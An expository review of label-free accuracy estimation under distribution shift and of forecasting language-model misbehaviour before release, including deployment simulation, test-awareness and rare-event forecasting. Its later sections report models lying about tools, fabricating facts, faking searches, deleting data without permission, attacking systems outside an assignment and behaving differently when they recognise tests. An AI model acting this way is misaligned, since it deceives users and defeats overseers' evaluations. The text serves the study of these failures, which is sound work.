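An evaluator about to release a classifier often has labelled test cases, unlabelled deployment inputs and the model itself. Researchers have proposed many ways to estimate the model's accuracy in deployment from these. Unlike the bound from disagreement discrepancy, such an estimate is a best guess that can be too high or too low. Garg and colleagues proved that no such method works for every shift, so each one has to assume something in place of the missing labels. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), most assume no conditional shift. Methods that rely on the model's own outputs also assume that changes in those outputs correspond to changes in its accuracy.

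### Average confidence

A classifier usually gives each possible answer a probability and outputs the most probable answer. The probability of that answer is the classifier's confidence. The simplest estimate of deployment accuracy is the average confidence over the deployment inputs.

Suppose the model in the running example is 95% confident on every short question and 70% confident on every long one. This matches its accuracy on the test, so it is calibrated there. Half the deployment questions are long, so its average confidence in deployment is 82.5%, which gives an estimated error of 17.5%. This estimate is correct if only the mix of questions has changed. If the long questions are also harder than those in the test, but the model is still 70% confident on them, the estimate stays at 17.5% while the true error is 22.5%.

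Many neural networks are overconfident even on the test. Suppose the model is 99% confident on short questions and 90% confident on long ones. Its average confidence on the test is 97.2%, but its accuracy is 90%. A common remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the scores behind the probabilities by a constant chosen on test data. Another method, difference of confidences, takes the drop in average confidence from the test to deployment and subtracts it from the test accuracy. Average confidence drops by only 2.7 points, from 97.2% to 94.5%, so the estimated error is 12.7%, still well below 17.5%.

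### Average thresholded confidence

Average thresholded confidence (ATC), the method of Garg and colleagues, only uses confidence to sort cases into two groups.

1. Measure the model's accuracy on the test.
2. Find the threshold for which the share of test cases with higher confidence equals that accuracy.
3. Estimate deployment accuracy as the share of deployment inputs with confidence above the same threshold.

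Suppose a model answers nine of ten test questions correctly, and its confidences are 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.94, 0.91, 0.88, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.60. Nine of these are above a threshold of 0.7, which matches the number of correct answers. If eight of ten deployment questions have a confidence above 0.7, the estimated accuracy is 80%.

The wrong test answer need not be the one with a confidence of 0.60. ATC only needs its mistakes to cancel out, because

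estimated error − true error = (share of right answers below the threshold) − (share of wrong answers above it).

ATC sets the threshold so that the share of test questions below it equals the test error, and assumes that the two stay equal in deployment. This can fail even under pure covariate shift. If 10% of short questions and 10% of long ones fall below the threshold, the estimate matches the test error of 10% but stays at 10% in deployment, where the error is 17.5%.

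In other cases the balance holds even under a large shift. Garg and colleagues prove this for a model that relies partly on a misleading cue. In a version with round numbers, the model adds up two pieces of evidence. One always points to the right answer, with a strength spread evenly between 1 and 5. The other, such as the background of a photo, has a strength of 2 and points to the wrong answer in 10% of test cases. The model errs in a quarter of those cases, when the reliable evidence is weaker than 2, so the test error is 2.5%. The model is more confident the further the total is from zero, and ATC puts the threshold at a distance of 0.5. A quarter of the misled cases also fall below this threshold, those with reliable evidence between 1.5 and 2.5, and no other cases do. If the cue misleads in 40% of deployment cases, the true error and the estimate both rise to 10%.

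Now suppose the deployment photos are also blurred, so that the reliable evidence lies between 1 and 2. The model is then wrong whenever the cue is misleading, so its error is 40%. Only half of those cases fall below the threshold, so ATC estimates an error of 20%.

In 2022, Garg and colleagues reported these average differences between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, using temperature scaling for both methods:

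| Shift | Average confidence | ATC |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images, new years and regions | 12.8 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews by new reviewers | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Online comments | 11.0 | 7.1 |
| Living things, same subgroups as in training | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subgroups | 26.1 | 11.4 |

The last row covers shifts where the classes stay the same but include new subtypes, such as when a model trained on some dog breeds is tested on others. Every method tested did much worse on these shifts.

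### Agreement on the line

An evaluator with several models can measure how often two of them give the same answer, which requires no labels. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that when accuracy in deployment follows a straight line against test accuracy, agreement usually does too. For neural networks, the two lines had almost the same slope a and intercept b. With Φ⁻¹ for the probit,

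Φ⁻¹(deployment agreement) = a × Φ⁻¹(test agreement) + b

Φ⁻¹(deployment accuracy) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(test accuracy) + b.

The evaluator fits the agreement line to all pairs of models, then applies it to each model's test accuracy to estimate its deployment accuracy. For example, suppose one pair agrees on 93.3% of test questions and 86.6% of deployment questions, another pair agrees on 84.1% and 76.1%, and the remaining pairs lie on the same line. On the probit scale, that line has a slope of 0.80 and an intercept of −0.09. A model with 90% test accuracy has a test probit of 1.28, so its predicted deployment probit is 0.80 × 1.28 − 0.09 = 0.93, which is an accuracy of 82.5%.

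A refinement, ALine-D, also uses how often the model in question agrees with the others in deployment. For models i and j, let A be the probit of a model's accuracy and G the probit of the pair's agreement, with a prime for deployment. Subtracting the agreement line from the average of the two accuracy lines removes b:

½(A′ᵢ + A′ⱼ) = G′ᵢⱼ + a × [½(Aᵢ + Aⱼ) − Gᵢⱼ].

The evaluator can estimate every term on the right side of the equation without deployment labels. Each pair of models gives one equation, so three models are enough to solve for the three unknown accuracies. With more models, the evaluator finds the accuracies that best fit all the equations.

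On eight shifts where agreement followed a line closely, ALine-D's accuracy estimates were off by 0.3 to 3.9 points on average, and ATC's by 0.7 to 4.4. On two shifts where agreement followed a line only weakly, the Camelyon17 tumour images and wildlife photos from new cameras, ALine-D's estimates were off by about 5 points and ATC's by about 12.

If the fit is poor, the evaluator can see that the estimate may be unreliable. Most other methods have no such check. But a good fit does not rule out errors that all the models share. Suppose a change in the law makes the old answer wrong for 10% of the long questions in the running example, and every model still gives the old answer. The agreement line stays the same because the models' outputs haven't changed. The estimated error stays at 17.5%, while the true error is 22.5%.

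Adapting the models can sometimes restore a weak line. Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*, updated image classifiers using unlabelled inputs from the shifted data. For CIFAR-10 images with added random noise, R² for agreement rose from 0.18 to 1.0, and the estimation error fell from 12.0 points to 2.3. After adaptation, the network's internal features for the original and noisy images differed almost only in scale, and Miller and colleagues had derived a straight line for that kind of shift. The better estimate applies to the adapted model, so it helps only if the developer deploys that version.

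### Models fine-tuned from the same base

Baek and colleagues mostly used networks trained from scratch. Developers now often start from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, and fine-tune it briefly for a task. Models fine-tuned this way from the same base may give nearly the same answers, including the same wrong ones.

*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) compared three ways of making such models differ: giving each model a different random starting point for its last layer (the head), showing it the training data in a different order, or training it on a different random subset. Only random heads reliably made the agreement line match the accuracy line. With the other two, the models agreed almost as often on shifted data as on the test even though their accuracy had fallen, so estimates based on agreement understated the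 drop.

| Average error as a percentage of true performance | Random heads | Data order | Data subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, artificial corruptions | 14.6% | 37.0% | 35.9% |
| Questions about Amazon reviews | 6.3% | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| Questions about Reddit posts | 3.5% | 9.6% | 13.9% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 11.7% | 15.4% | 15.5% |

Combining different language models, including GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2, also worked well. For questions about Amazon reviews, ALine-D's average error in estimating accuracy was 3.6%, compared with 24.4% for ATC. ATC was often better where the linear trend in agreement was weak. On one set of noisy ImageNet photos, its error was 13%, compared with 50% for ALine-D.

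These results are for small or old models that choose a label or mark a passage in a text. The method failed when the researchers compared successive training checkpoints of the language model OLMo 7B without fine-tuning them for the task. This is a serious limitation because people mostly use today's chatbots without fine-tuning them for each task.

### ODP-Bench

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten label-free methods on 29 shifted datasets, 27 of images and two of text, with 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, it calculated the rank correlation between a method's scores and the models' true accuracies, which is 1 when the method ranks the models correctly and −1 when it reverses their order. It called a method effective on a dataset if the correlation was above 0.7.

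The four best methods overall were ATC, agreement on the line, neighbourhood invariance and COTT. Neighbourhood invariance measures how often a model's answer stays the same when someone slightly alters the image, so it assumes that stable answers tend to be right. COTT compares the classes the model predicts in deployment with the true class frequencies in the pre-deployment test, which can mislead if those frequencies change.

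| Method | Datasets where effective | Hair colour | Chest X-rays | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the line | 20 of 29 | 0.16 | −0.53 | −0.64 |
| ATC | 19 of 29 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| COTT | 18 of 29 | −0.83 | −0.85 | 0.67 |
| Neighbourhood invariance | 15 of 27 | 0.03 | −0.79 | −0.51 |

No method was reliable on every dataset. Nine of the ten were effective on the CIFAR images with artificial corruptions, which earlier papers had used most. None was effective on the hair-colour data or on either of two sets of wildlife photos from new cameras.

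The worst results came from three datasets in which the shifted cases belong to a subgroup that contradicts a pattern in the training data. In the hair-colour data, most blond people in the training photos are women, and the shifted photos show blond men. The models confidently label these men as not blond, so their errors can't be detected from their confidence. When Yu and colleagues instead split another dataset into subgroups that did not contradict a learned pattern, agreement and ATC worked about as well as usual. This suggests that the failure is caused by the misleading cue rather than by how narrow the subgroup is.

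These correlations measure how well a method ranks models, so a method with a high correlation can still give inaccurate accuracy estimates. The comparison also doesn't include ranking models by test accuracy as one of its ten methods. Agreement on the line reached a correlation of 0.996 on the re-collected ImageNet test, but Miller and colleagues had found that accuracy on the original test alone predicts accuracy on the re-collected one almost perfectly. A label-free method is useful for choosing a model only if it ranks models better than test accuracy does, and this comparison cannot show whether any of the ten methods does.

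### Language models that write free text

Two classifiers agree when they choose the same label. Two written answers can mean the same thing in different words, or reach the same conclusion but differ in the details, so the evaluator needs a rule or another model to decide whether they match. Confidence is also harder to define for written answers. A language model gives a probability to each token (a word or part of a word), and a correct sentence can have a low probability because there are many other ways to phrase it.

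Most work therefore uses tasks with checkable answers. *Entropy Sentinel* (2026) records how uncertain a model is about each token as it answers science and maths questions. It trains a predictor on a few labelled benchmarks to estimate the probability that an answer is right, then averages these probabilities over an unseen benchmark to estimate accuracy. *An Efficient and Effective Evaluator for Text2SQL Models* (2026) estimates how often a model turns questions into correct database queries. It measures how much the new questions differ from the model's training data, and uses synthetic datasets to learn how that difference relates to accuracy. Both methods use labels from elsewhere in place of deployment labels, and assume that the relationships they learn from those labels also hold on the new data.

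Token uncertainty can fail to track accuracy. In *Descriptive versus Regulatory Uncertainty in Bounded Predictive Systems* (2026), a 70-billion-parameter Llama model got 100%, 67% and 17% of answers right on three kinds of task, while its average uncertainty per token barely changed. All the reported accuracies are multiples of one sixth, which suggests that each kind of task had very few questions, so this example can't be used to estimate how often the problem occurs.

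Code provides stronger evidence, because running tests shows whether a program works. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had two models write programs and then judge their own work with a single yes or no. The benchmarks were LiveCodeBench (algorithm puzzles) and BigCodeBench (practical tasks using software libraries).

| Model | Benchmark | Programs the model accepted | Programs that passed the tests |
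|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | LiveCodeBench | 58% | 55% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | BigCodeBench | 72% | 40% |
| gpt-oss-20b | LiveCodeBench | 45% | 80% |
| gpt-oss-20b | BigCodeBench | 43% | 46% |

The acceptance rate would have been a poor estimate of how performance changes from LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench. For Qwen3-Coder, acceptance rose by 13 points while the pass rate fell by 15. For gpt-oss, acceptance fell by 2 points while the pass rate fell by 35. The researchers had gpt-oss judge without reasoning first, which lowered its accuracy somewhat, so a judge that reasons might do better.

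The models' confidence was more useful for telling working programs from failing ones than for estimating the pass rate. On this task, where an AUC of 0.5 is chance, Qwen3-Coder's confidence scored about 0.82 on LiveCodeBench and 0.65 on BigCodeBench. Much of this performance came from recognising hard problems. When Campos and colleagues changed the programming language and compared programs written for the same problem, every method's AUC was between 0.58 and 0.64.

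Another approach is to measure how consistently a model answers. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses agreement between a model's answers to calibrate its confidence. When the language of the maths problems changed, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities, although the method's formal guarantee no longer holds under such a shift. Consistent answers can still be wrong. In *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026), where a model extracts names from financial text, agreement among repeated answers was fairly well calibrated overall. But on news and tweets, accuracy fell at the highest levels of agreement, where the model repeated the same wrong answers.

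Agreement between different language models is also an imperfect sign of accuracy, because models often make the same mistakes. *Evaluating LLMs Without Oracle Feedback* (2025) reports that consistency between two models correlates strongly with a model's labeling accuracy. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on another, at least about twice the rate expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors.

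The figure was 87% in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions there, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Free numerical answers show the same pattern. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 models for rough estimates of unknown quantities. After limiting the influence of extreme values, it found a correlation of about 0.65 between two models' errors across questions.

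Agreement on the line can still work when models share errors, because they share errors on the test too. The estimate becomes too optimistic if shared errors make up a larger fraction of all errors in deployment than on the test. None of these three papers measured whether that happens.

Some shifts cannot be detected from the text. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies changes in facts that a model cannot recover from its input, such as a user's circumstances that the request leaves out. It proposes calculating the worst performance over a range of plausible shifts. This gives a lower bound instead of a single estimate, but requires a judgement about how large an effect the omitted facts could have.

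### Raising an alarm and certifying a level

Label-free estimates are best supported for ranking shifts by severity for one model. Baek and colleagues compared ALine-D's estimates for a small image network with its true accuracy on every artificial corruption of CIFAR-10, at every severity level, and found a rank correlation of 0.995. An evaluator with several groups of prospective users could use such a ranking to decide whose inputs to label first. The ranking is less reliable on natural shifts, so the evaluator should also label some randomly chosen cases from the groups that look safe.

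A sharp fall in estimated accuracy is also a good reason to delay a release and collect labels. An estimate that doesn't fall is much weaker evidence in favor of release, because confident or shared mistakes don't lower it. Suppose the developer in the running example will release the model only if its deployment error is below 20%. The model would pass with an estimated error of 17.5%, but if the long questions are harder, its true error is 22.5%. Without assumptions about how the model's outputs relate to its mistakes, the developer needs a random sample of deployment labels to certify that the error is below the limit.

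## Language models: forecasts before release compared with real use

Grading a model's replies to real users' messages before release removes much of the guesswork in label-free estimates. Williams and colleagues did this for several OpenAI models, using a method they call deployment simulation. They had each model write the next reply in past conversations with an earlier model, graded those replies to predict rates of misbehaviour, and compared the predictions with the rates in real use. The method doesn't require a new set of test prompts for each kind of misbehaviour.

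### How deployment simulation works

The past conversations are a random sample of recent ones, with identifying information removed. Three steps remain after the candidate model writes its replies.

1. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for new kinds of misbehaviour.
2. Fix a grading procedure for each kind. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
3. After release, apply the same procedure to real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

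Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4). Of the 20 categories they tracked, eleven concern content such as hate or encouragement of self-harm, and most of the others concern dishonesty, such as telling a user that work is continuing in the background when it isn't. The sample excluded business customers, software developers using OpenAI's programming interface, conversations with attached files, and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data.

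Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded every reply, so both the forecast and the outcome are rates of flagged replies. The grader's mistakes can make a forecast look more accurate than it is. Suppose the grader wrongly flags 20 of every 100,000 replies, and the true rate of a behaviour is 5 per 100,000 in the simulation and 10 in real use. The forecast is then 25 and the outcome 30, which looks accurate even though the true rate was twice as high in real use as in the simulation.

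### Predicting whether misbehaviour will rise or fall

OpenAI's existing adversarial tests, made up of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved, cover nine of the content categories. Williams and colleagues compared how well the simulation and these tests predicted whether a category would become more or less common with the next release. In 13 cases across three releases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of them (92%), and the adversarial tests did so in seven (54%). Across all 20 categories, the simulation predicted the right direction for 84% of changes this large.

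Thirteen cases is a small sample, and three of them concern extremism. No model failed any adversarial prompt in that category, so the adversarial tests could not predict a change in either direction. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and the adversarial tests seven times. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the adversarial tests in 16.

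Adversarial tests can also wrongly predict the direction of a change in real use. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, the share of unsafe replies to the adversarial prompts about violent crime rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, but in real use the rate of such replies fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000, as the simulation had predicted. This can happen if a model gets worse on unusually hard prompts but better on the ordinary ones that make up most of its use.

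### Predicting the rate

Williams and colleagues compared 60 predicted rates, one for each category in each of three releases, with the real rates. The correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5, with some errors roughly ten times larger.

The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that simply repeats GPT-5.2's rates. These are some of the forecasts, per 100,000 replies:

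| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would become three times as common. Its largest error was for calculator hacking, where the real rate was 21 times the forecast. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.

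The study's main statistical test compared the simulation's forecasts with forecasts that simply repeated the previous model's rates. It scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the observed counts. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66), so the test did not show that it was better overall. The average depends heavily on a few common behaviours, and the simulation would have had the better average if fabricated facts had been excluded.

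Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation had a smaller error than a forecast of no change in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But a forecast of no change is bound to do badly in those categories, and nobody knows before release which ones they will be. In the nine categories that changed less, the simulation had the smaller error in only three. A developer might still prefer the simulation, since failing to foresee a large rise can do more harm than several small errors.

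### When the forecasts were made

The researchers registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day. The main results come from these April forecasts. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

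After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found and corrected two mistakes that had favoured the simulation. One had made the forecasts based on adversarial tests too weak, and the other had understated GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts. The table gives the probability of results at least this favourable to the simulation if it were no better than the alternative.

| Version of the forecasts | Against the previous model's rates | Against adversarial tests |
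|---|---|---|
| Registered before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised after release, outcomes unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after seeing the outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The only forecasts available before release did not beat either alternative at the usual 5% significance level. The final comparison with the adversarial tests is narrowly significant at that level, but Williams and colleagues say it should not count as confirmatory because they had already seen the outcomes when they corrected it.

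OpenAI also trained the models, ran the simulation, chose the graders and measured the outcomes. Registering the forecasts and publishing the corrections make selective reporting less likely. But outsiders cannot repeat the comparison because they do not have access to the private conversations it requires.

### Changed conversations or an unfaithful environment

A forecast can fail because users bring different conversations to the new model, or because the model behaves differently in the simulation even when the conversation is the same. After release, the researchers could separate these causes by also simulating GPT-5.4 on its own users' conversations. The error then splits into two factors:

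forecast / real rate = (simulated rate on old conversations / simulated rate on new conversations) × (simulated rate on new conversations / real rate).

The first factor measures the effect of changed conversations, which is a covariate shift. The second measures how far the simulated environment differs from the real one, a difference that acts like a conditional shift because the same conversation leads to different behaviour. The two can partly cancel, as other covariate and conditional shifts can.

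The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21, so the environment must have made the forecast for calculator hacking at least eight times too low. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the software behind ChatGPT, a problem they say they have since fixed.

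This is encouraging because a developer can test the environment before release by simulating the old model on its own conversations and comparing the results with its known rates. However, they cannot check in advance how users will respond to the new model. The changes in conversations were also fairly small here, since each release replaced a similar model in the same product. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that the method would work after a major change in a model's capabilities.

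The researchers sampled conversations from a long period to cover more kinds of use, but later concluded that the most recent ones might have been a better choice for forecasting. For the typical category, rates of misbehaviour varied more during a single model's time in use than from one model to the next. OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during these periods, so changes in users' behaviour may explain only part of the variation.

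### Simulating the tools of a coding agent

An environment is harder to reproduce when the model acts as an agent, such as a coding assistant that edits files and runs programs. A single task can involve hundreds of actions, and the result of each depends on the state of other systems. If the candidate model could use the real systems, it might delete data or leak secrets during the test. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model simulate the result of each action.

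They gave this tool simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results, and read-only access to some network services. To measure realism, they showed a judge model a real and a simulated ending to the same task and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated ending as the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources, and 49.5% when it had all of them. A judge that could not tell the endings apart would do so 50% of the time.

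This test used about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI staff. A simulation can look realistic without producing a realistic rate of misbehaviour, so the researchers also simulated GPT-5.4 on its own tasks. Its rates of misaligned behaviour in simulation were close to those in real use.

### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI now publishes forecasts of this kind in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. It based its GPT-5.5 forecasts on conversations with GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the company had changed its simulation too much to compare those forecasts fairly with what happened after release. A developer that improves its method needs to keep the old version running until it has checked the old forecasts.

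OpenAI predicted that the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, would have about the same overall rate of disallowed content as GPT-5.5, with a 40% rise in sexual content. It compared simulated rates for both models, rather than Sol's simulated rate with GPT-5.5's real one, so any bias that affects both simulations equally cancels out. OpenAI also simulated GPT-5.5 on that model's own conversations. The simulated and real rates differed by a median factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour.

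OpenAI separately simulated Sol as a coding agent for its own staff. The simulation predicted more severe misaligned actions, such as deleting data without permission, than with GPT-5.5, and monitoring of real use within the company found an increase of similar size. This supports the method, although some of the simulated tasks came from staff who were already using a near-final version of Sol, which made the forecast easier than one based only on tasks given to the old model.

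OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) compared Astra with Sol on 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitor flagged severe misaligned actions 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large. But OpenAI cautions that the result is better evidence about use within the company than about use by customers, who bring different tasks.

### WildChat as a public substitute

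Evaluators outside a company can try the same method with public conversations. WildChat is a collection of about a million chatbot conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users had free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to have their conversations released. Williams and colleagues took 100,000 of the conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply.

Forecasts from WildChat differed from the real rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a behaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

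Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five OpenAI models. For each behaviour, they ranked the models by how often they showed it on WildChat and by how often they showed it in real use. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.57. The predicted rates were rough, with 95% of them within a factor of 11 of the real rate. Even so, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking about as often on WildChat as in real use, although the WildChat conversations were more than a year older than the model.

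Forecasts based on WildChat were much less accurate for behaviours linked to tools and longer tasks. The average error for six such categories was about 37 times that for the others. Two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting, so failures that develop over a long task had little chance to appear.

Graders use a model's private reasoning to judge whether it is being dishonest, but outside evaluators usually can't see that reasoning either. Without it, the average forecasting error for misaligned behaviour in Williams and colleagues' study rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, which could be due to chance. In Sheahan and Carroll's larger comparison, errors grew most for concealed uncertainty, where they roughly tripled.

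Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with an OpenAI model as the judge. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models in invented conversations, the two rankings were almost identical. This shows only that the two tests give similar results, because Sheahan and Carroll had no rates from real use for other companies' models. WildChat may also suit OpenAI's models better because its conversations were with earlier OpenAI models.

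### When a model can recognise a test

Most other safety tests do not look like ordinary use. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to read complete conversations and coding tasks and decide whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of cases from each traditional test as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. OpenAI reports a rate of 5.1% for simulated conversations, almost the same as for real ones.

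These figures put a lower limit on the H-divergence, which is twice the largest difference, for any classifier in a given class, between the probability of flagging a test sample and the probability of flagging a sample from real use. For a class that contains this detector, the H-divergence between any of these traditional tests and real use is at least 2 × (0.989 − 0.0538) = 1.87, out of a maximum of 2. The detector relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions and requests for a file named "solution.py", so part of the divergence reflects a difference in tasks that would exist even if the model had no concept of a test.

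A high divergence does not show that a model behaves differently in tests and in real use. The detector would give the same results for each of these two models. The first misbehaves in 0.1% of test cases and ignores whether it is being tested. If the tasks are otherwise similar, it will also misbehave in about 0.1% of real conversations. The second behaves well whenever it thinks it is being tested and misbehaves 10% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 98.9% of tests and mistakes 5.38% of real conversations for tests, it will misbehave in 0.11% of test cases and 9.5% of real conversations.

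In alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception and cheating, GPT-5.2 reasoned about how it would be graded or monitored in 62% to 76% of cases, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. Monitors that read its reasoning judged that such thoughts influenced its decisions more often in alignment tests than in simulated conversations. These judgements are only interpretations, since a model may mention a test that doesn't affect its behaviour or fail to mention one that does.

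The results for Astra are harder to interpret. In the simulated coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original tasks. OpenAI notes that the last figure is not directly comparable because several different models had carried out the original tasks. When OpenAI removed every task in which either model had shown such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer before. This makes it less likely that stated awareness explains Astra's lower rate of severe flags, but unstated awareness could still have had an effect. Transformer, a publication about AI, notes that Astra puts less of its reasoning into words than earlier models did, so its true rate of awareness may be higher.

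Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra showed awareness of being tested in 41% of cases at a high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about how well aligned the model was.

Recognizing a test could also make a model look worse than it is, if it takes risks because it believes nothing is real. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra simulated security exercises in which it could attack software projects outside the assignment. Astra attacked such projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in two of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated, but AISI could not tell how much this affected its actions. To find out, an evaluator would have to change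 what the model believes about the setting while keeping the task and permissions the same.

### Failures too rare to appear in the test

Even a perfectly realistic simulation can miss a failure if the sample is too small. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in N independent cases is (1 − p)^N, which equals 5% when p is about 3/N. If a test finds no failures in a million cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3 per million, or about 3,000 failures in a billion uses.

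OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Finding an unfamiliar behaviour takes more examples than measuring a known one. For GPT-5.4, the researchers assumed that their audit would detect any new kind of misbehaviour appearing at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. Their only evidence for this assumption was one success in a retrospective test, where the audit found calculator hacking in simulated conversations with GPT-5.1. Calculator hacking was fairly common in those conversations.

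Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily, then weighting the results to correct for this. Suppose a failure can occur only in conversations about one topic, which make up 0.1% of use. If a million simulated conversations about that topic contain no failures, the rate within the topic is at most about 3 per million, so the rate across all use is at most about 3 per billion. This limit is too low if the failure can also occur in conversations about other topics, so the calculation depends on knowing where the failure can occur.

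### Forecasting from near misses

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures each prompt's elicitation probability, the probability that the model's reply will show a given behaviour. It uses the highest probabilities in a small test to predict the highest in a much larger set of prompts. Counting failures instead would not distinguish a prompt that causes a failure in one of every hundred replies from one that almost never does, if neither caused a failure in the test.

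Let p(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes, suggests that for many distributions, log(−log p(n)) falls linearly with log n when n is large. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts then reduces −log p(n) by the same factor.

For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in a thousand. In base 10, −log p has halved from 6 to 3. The forecast assumes it halves again with each further tenfold drop in prompt frequency, to 1.5 for one prompt in 10,000 (a probability of 3%) and 0.75 for one in 100,000 (18%). A test of 1,000 prompts might produce no failures and still predict that a few prompts in a large deployment would often cause them.

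Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest values in the test, so chance can affect it strongly. If the value for one prompt in 1,000 had been 0.04% instead of 0.1%, the forecast for one prompt in 100,000 would have been 8% instead of 18%.

The same line forecasts three quantities: the elicitation probability of the worst prompt in a deployment, the share of prompts whose probability exceeds some threshold, and the chance that at least one reply will show the behaviour. This last chance can be high even if no single prompt is likely to elicit the behaviour. With 100,000 prompts that each have a one in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

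### How accurate the rare-event forecasts were

The misuse experiments in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* covered requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. The researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of them as a test and up to 90,000 others as a simulated deployment, and tried the method on two Claude models and their base versions. The method fits a line to the ten highest test scores, which are rescaled elicitation probabilities. For comparison, the researchers also fitted a bell curve to all the test scores.

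| Forecast | Average error, extreme values | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Worst prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold, from 1,000 test prompts | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| At least one failure, from 1,000 test prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

These errors are in powers of ten, so 0.76 is a factor of about 6 and 1.7 a factor of about 50. The average for the worst prompt combines good and very bad forecasts, since 72% were within a factor of ten. A forecast that is too low can make an unsafe release look safe. Forecasts from the extreme values were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for those from the bell curve.

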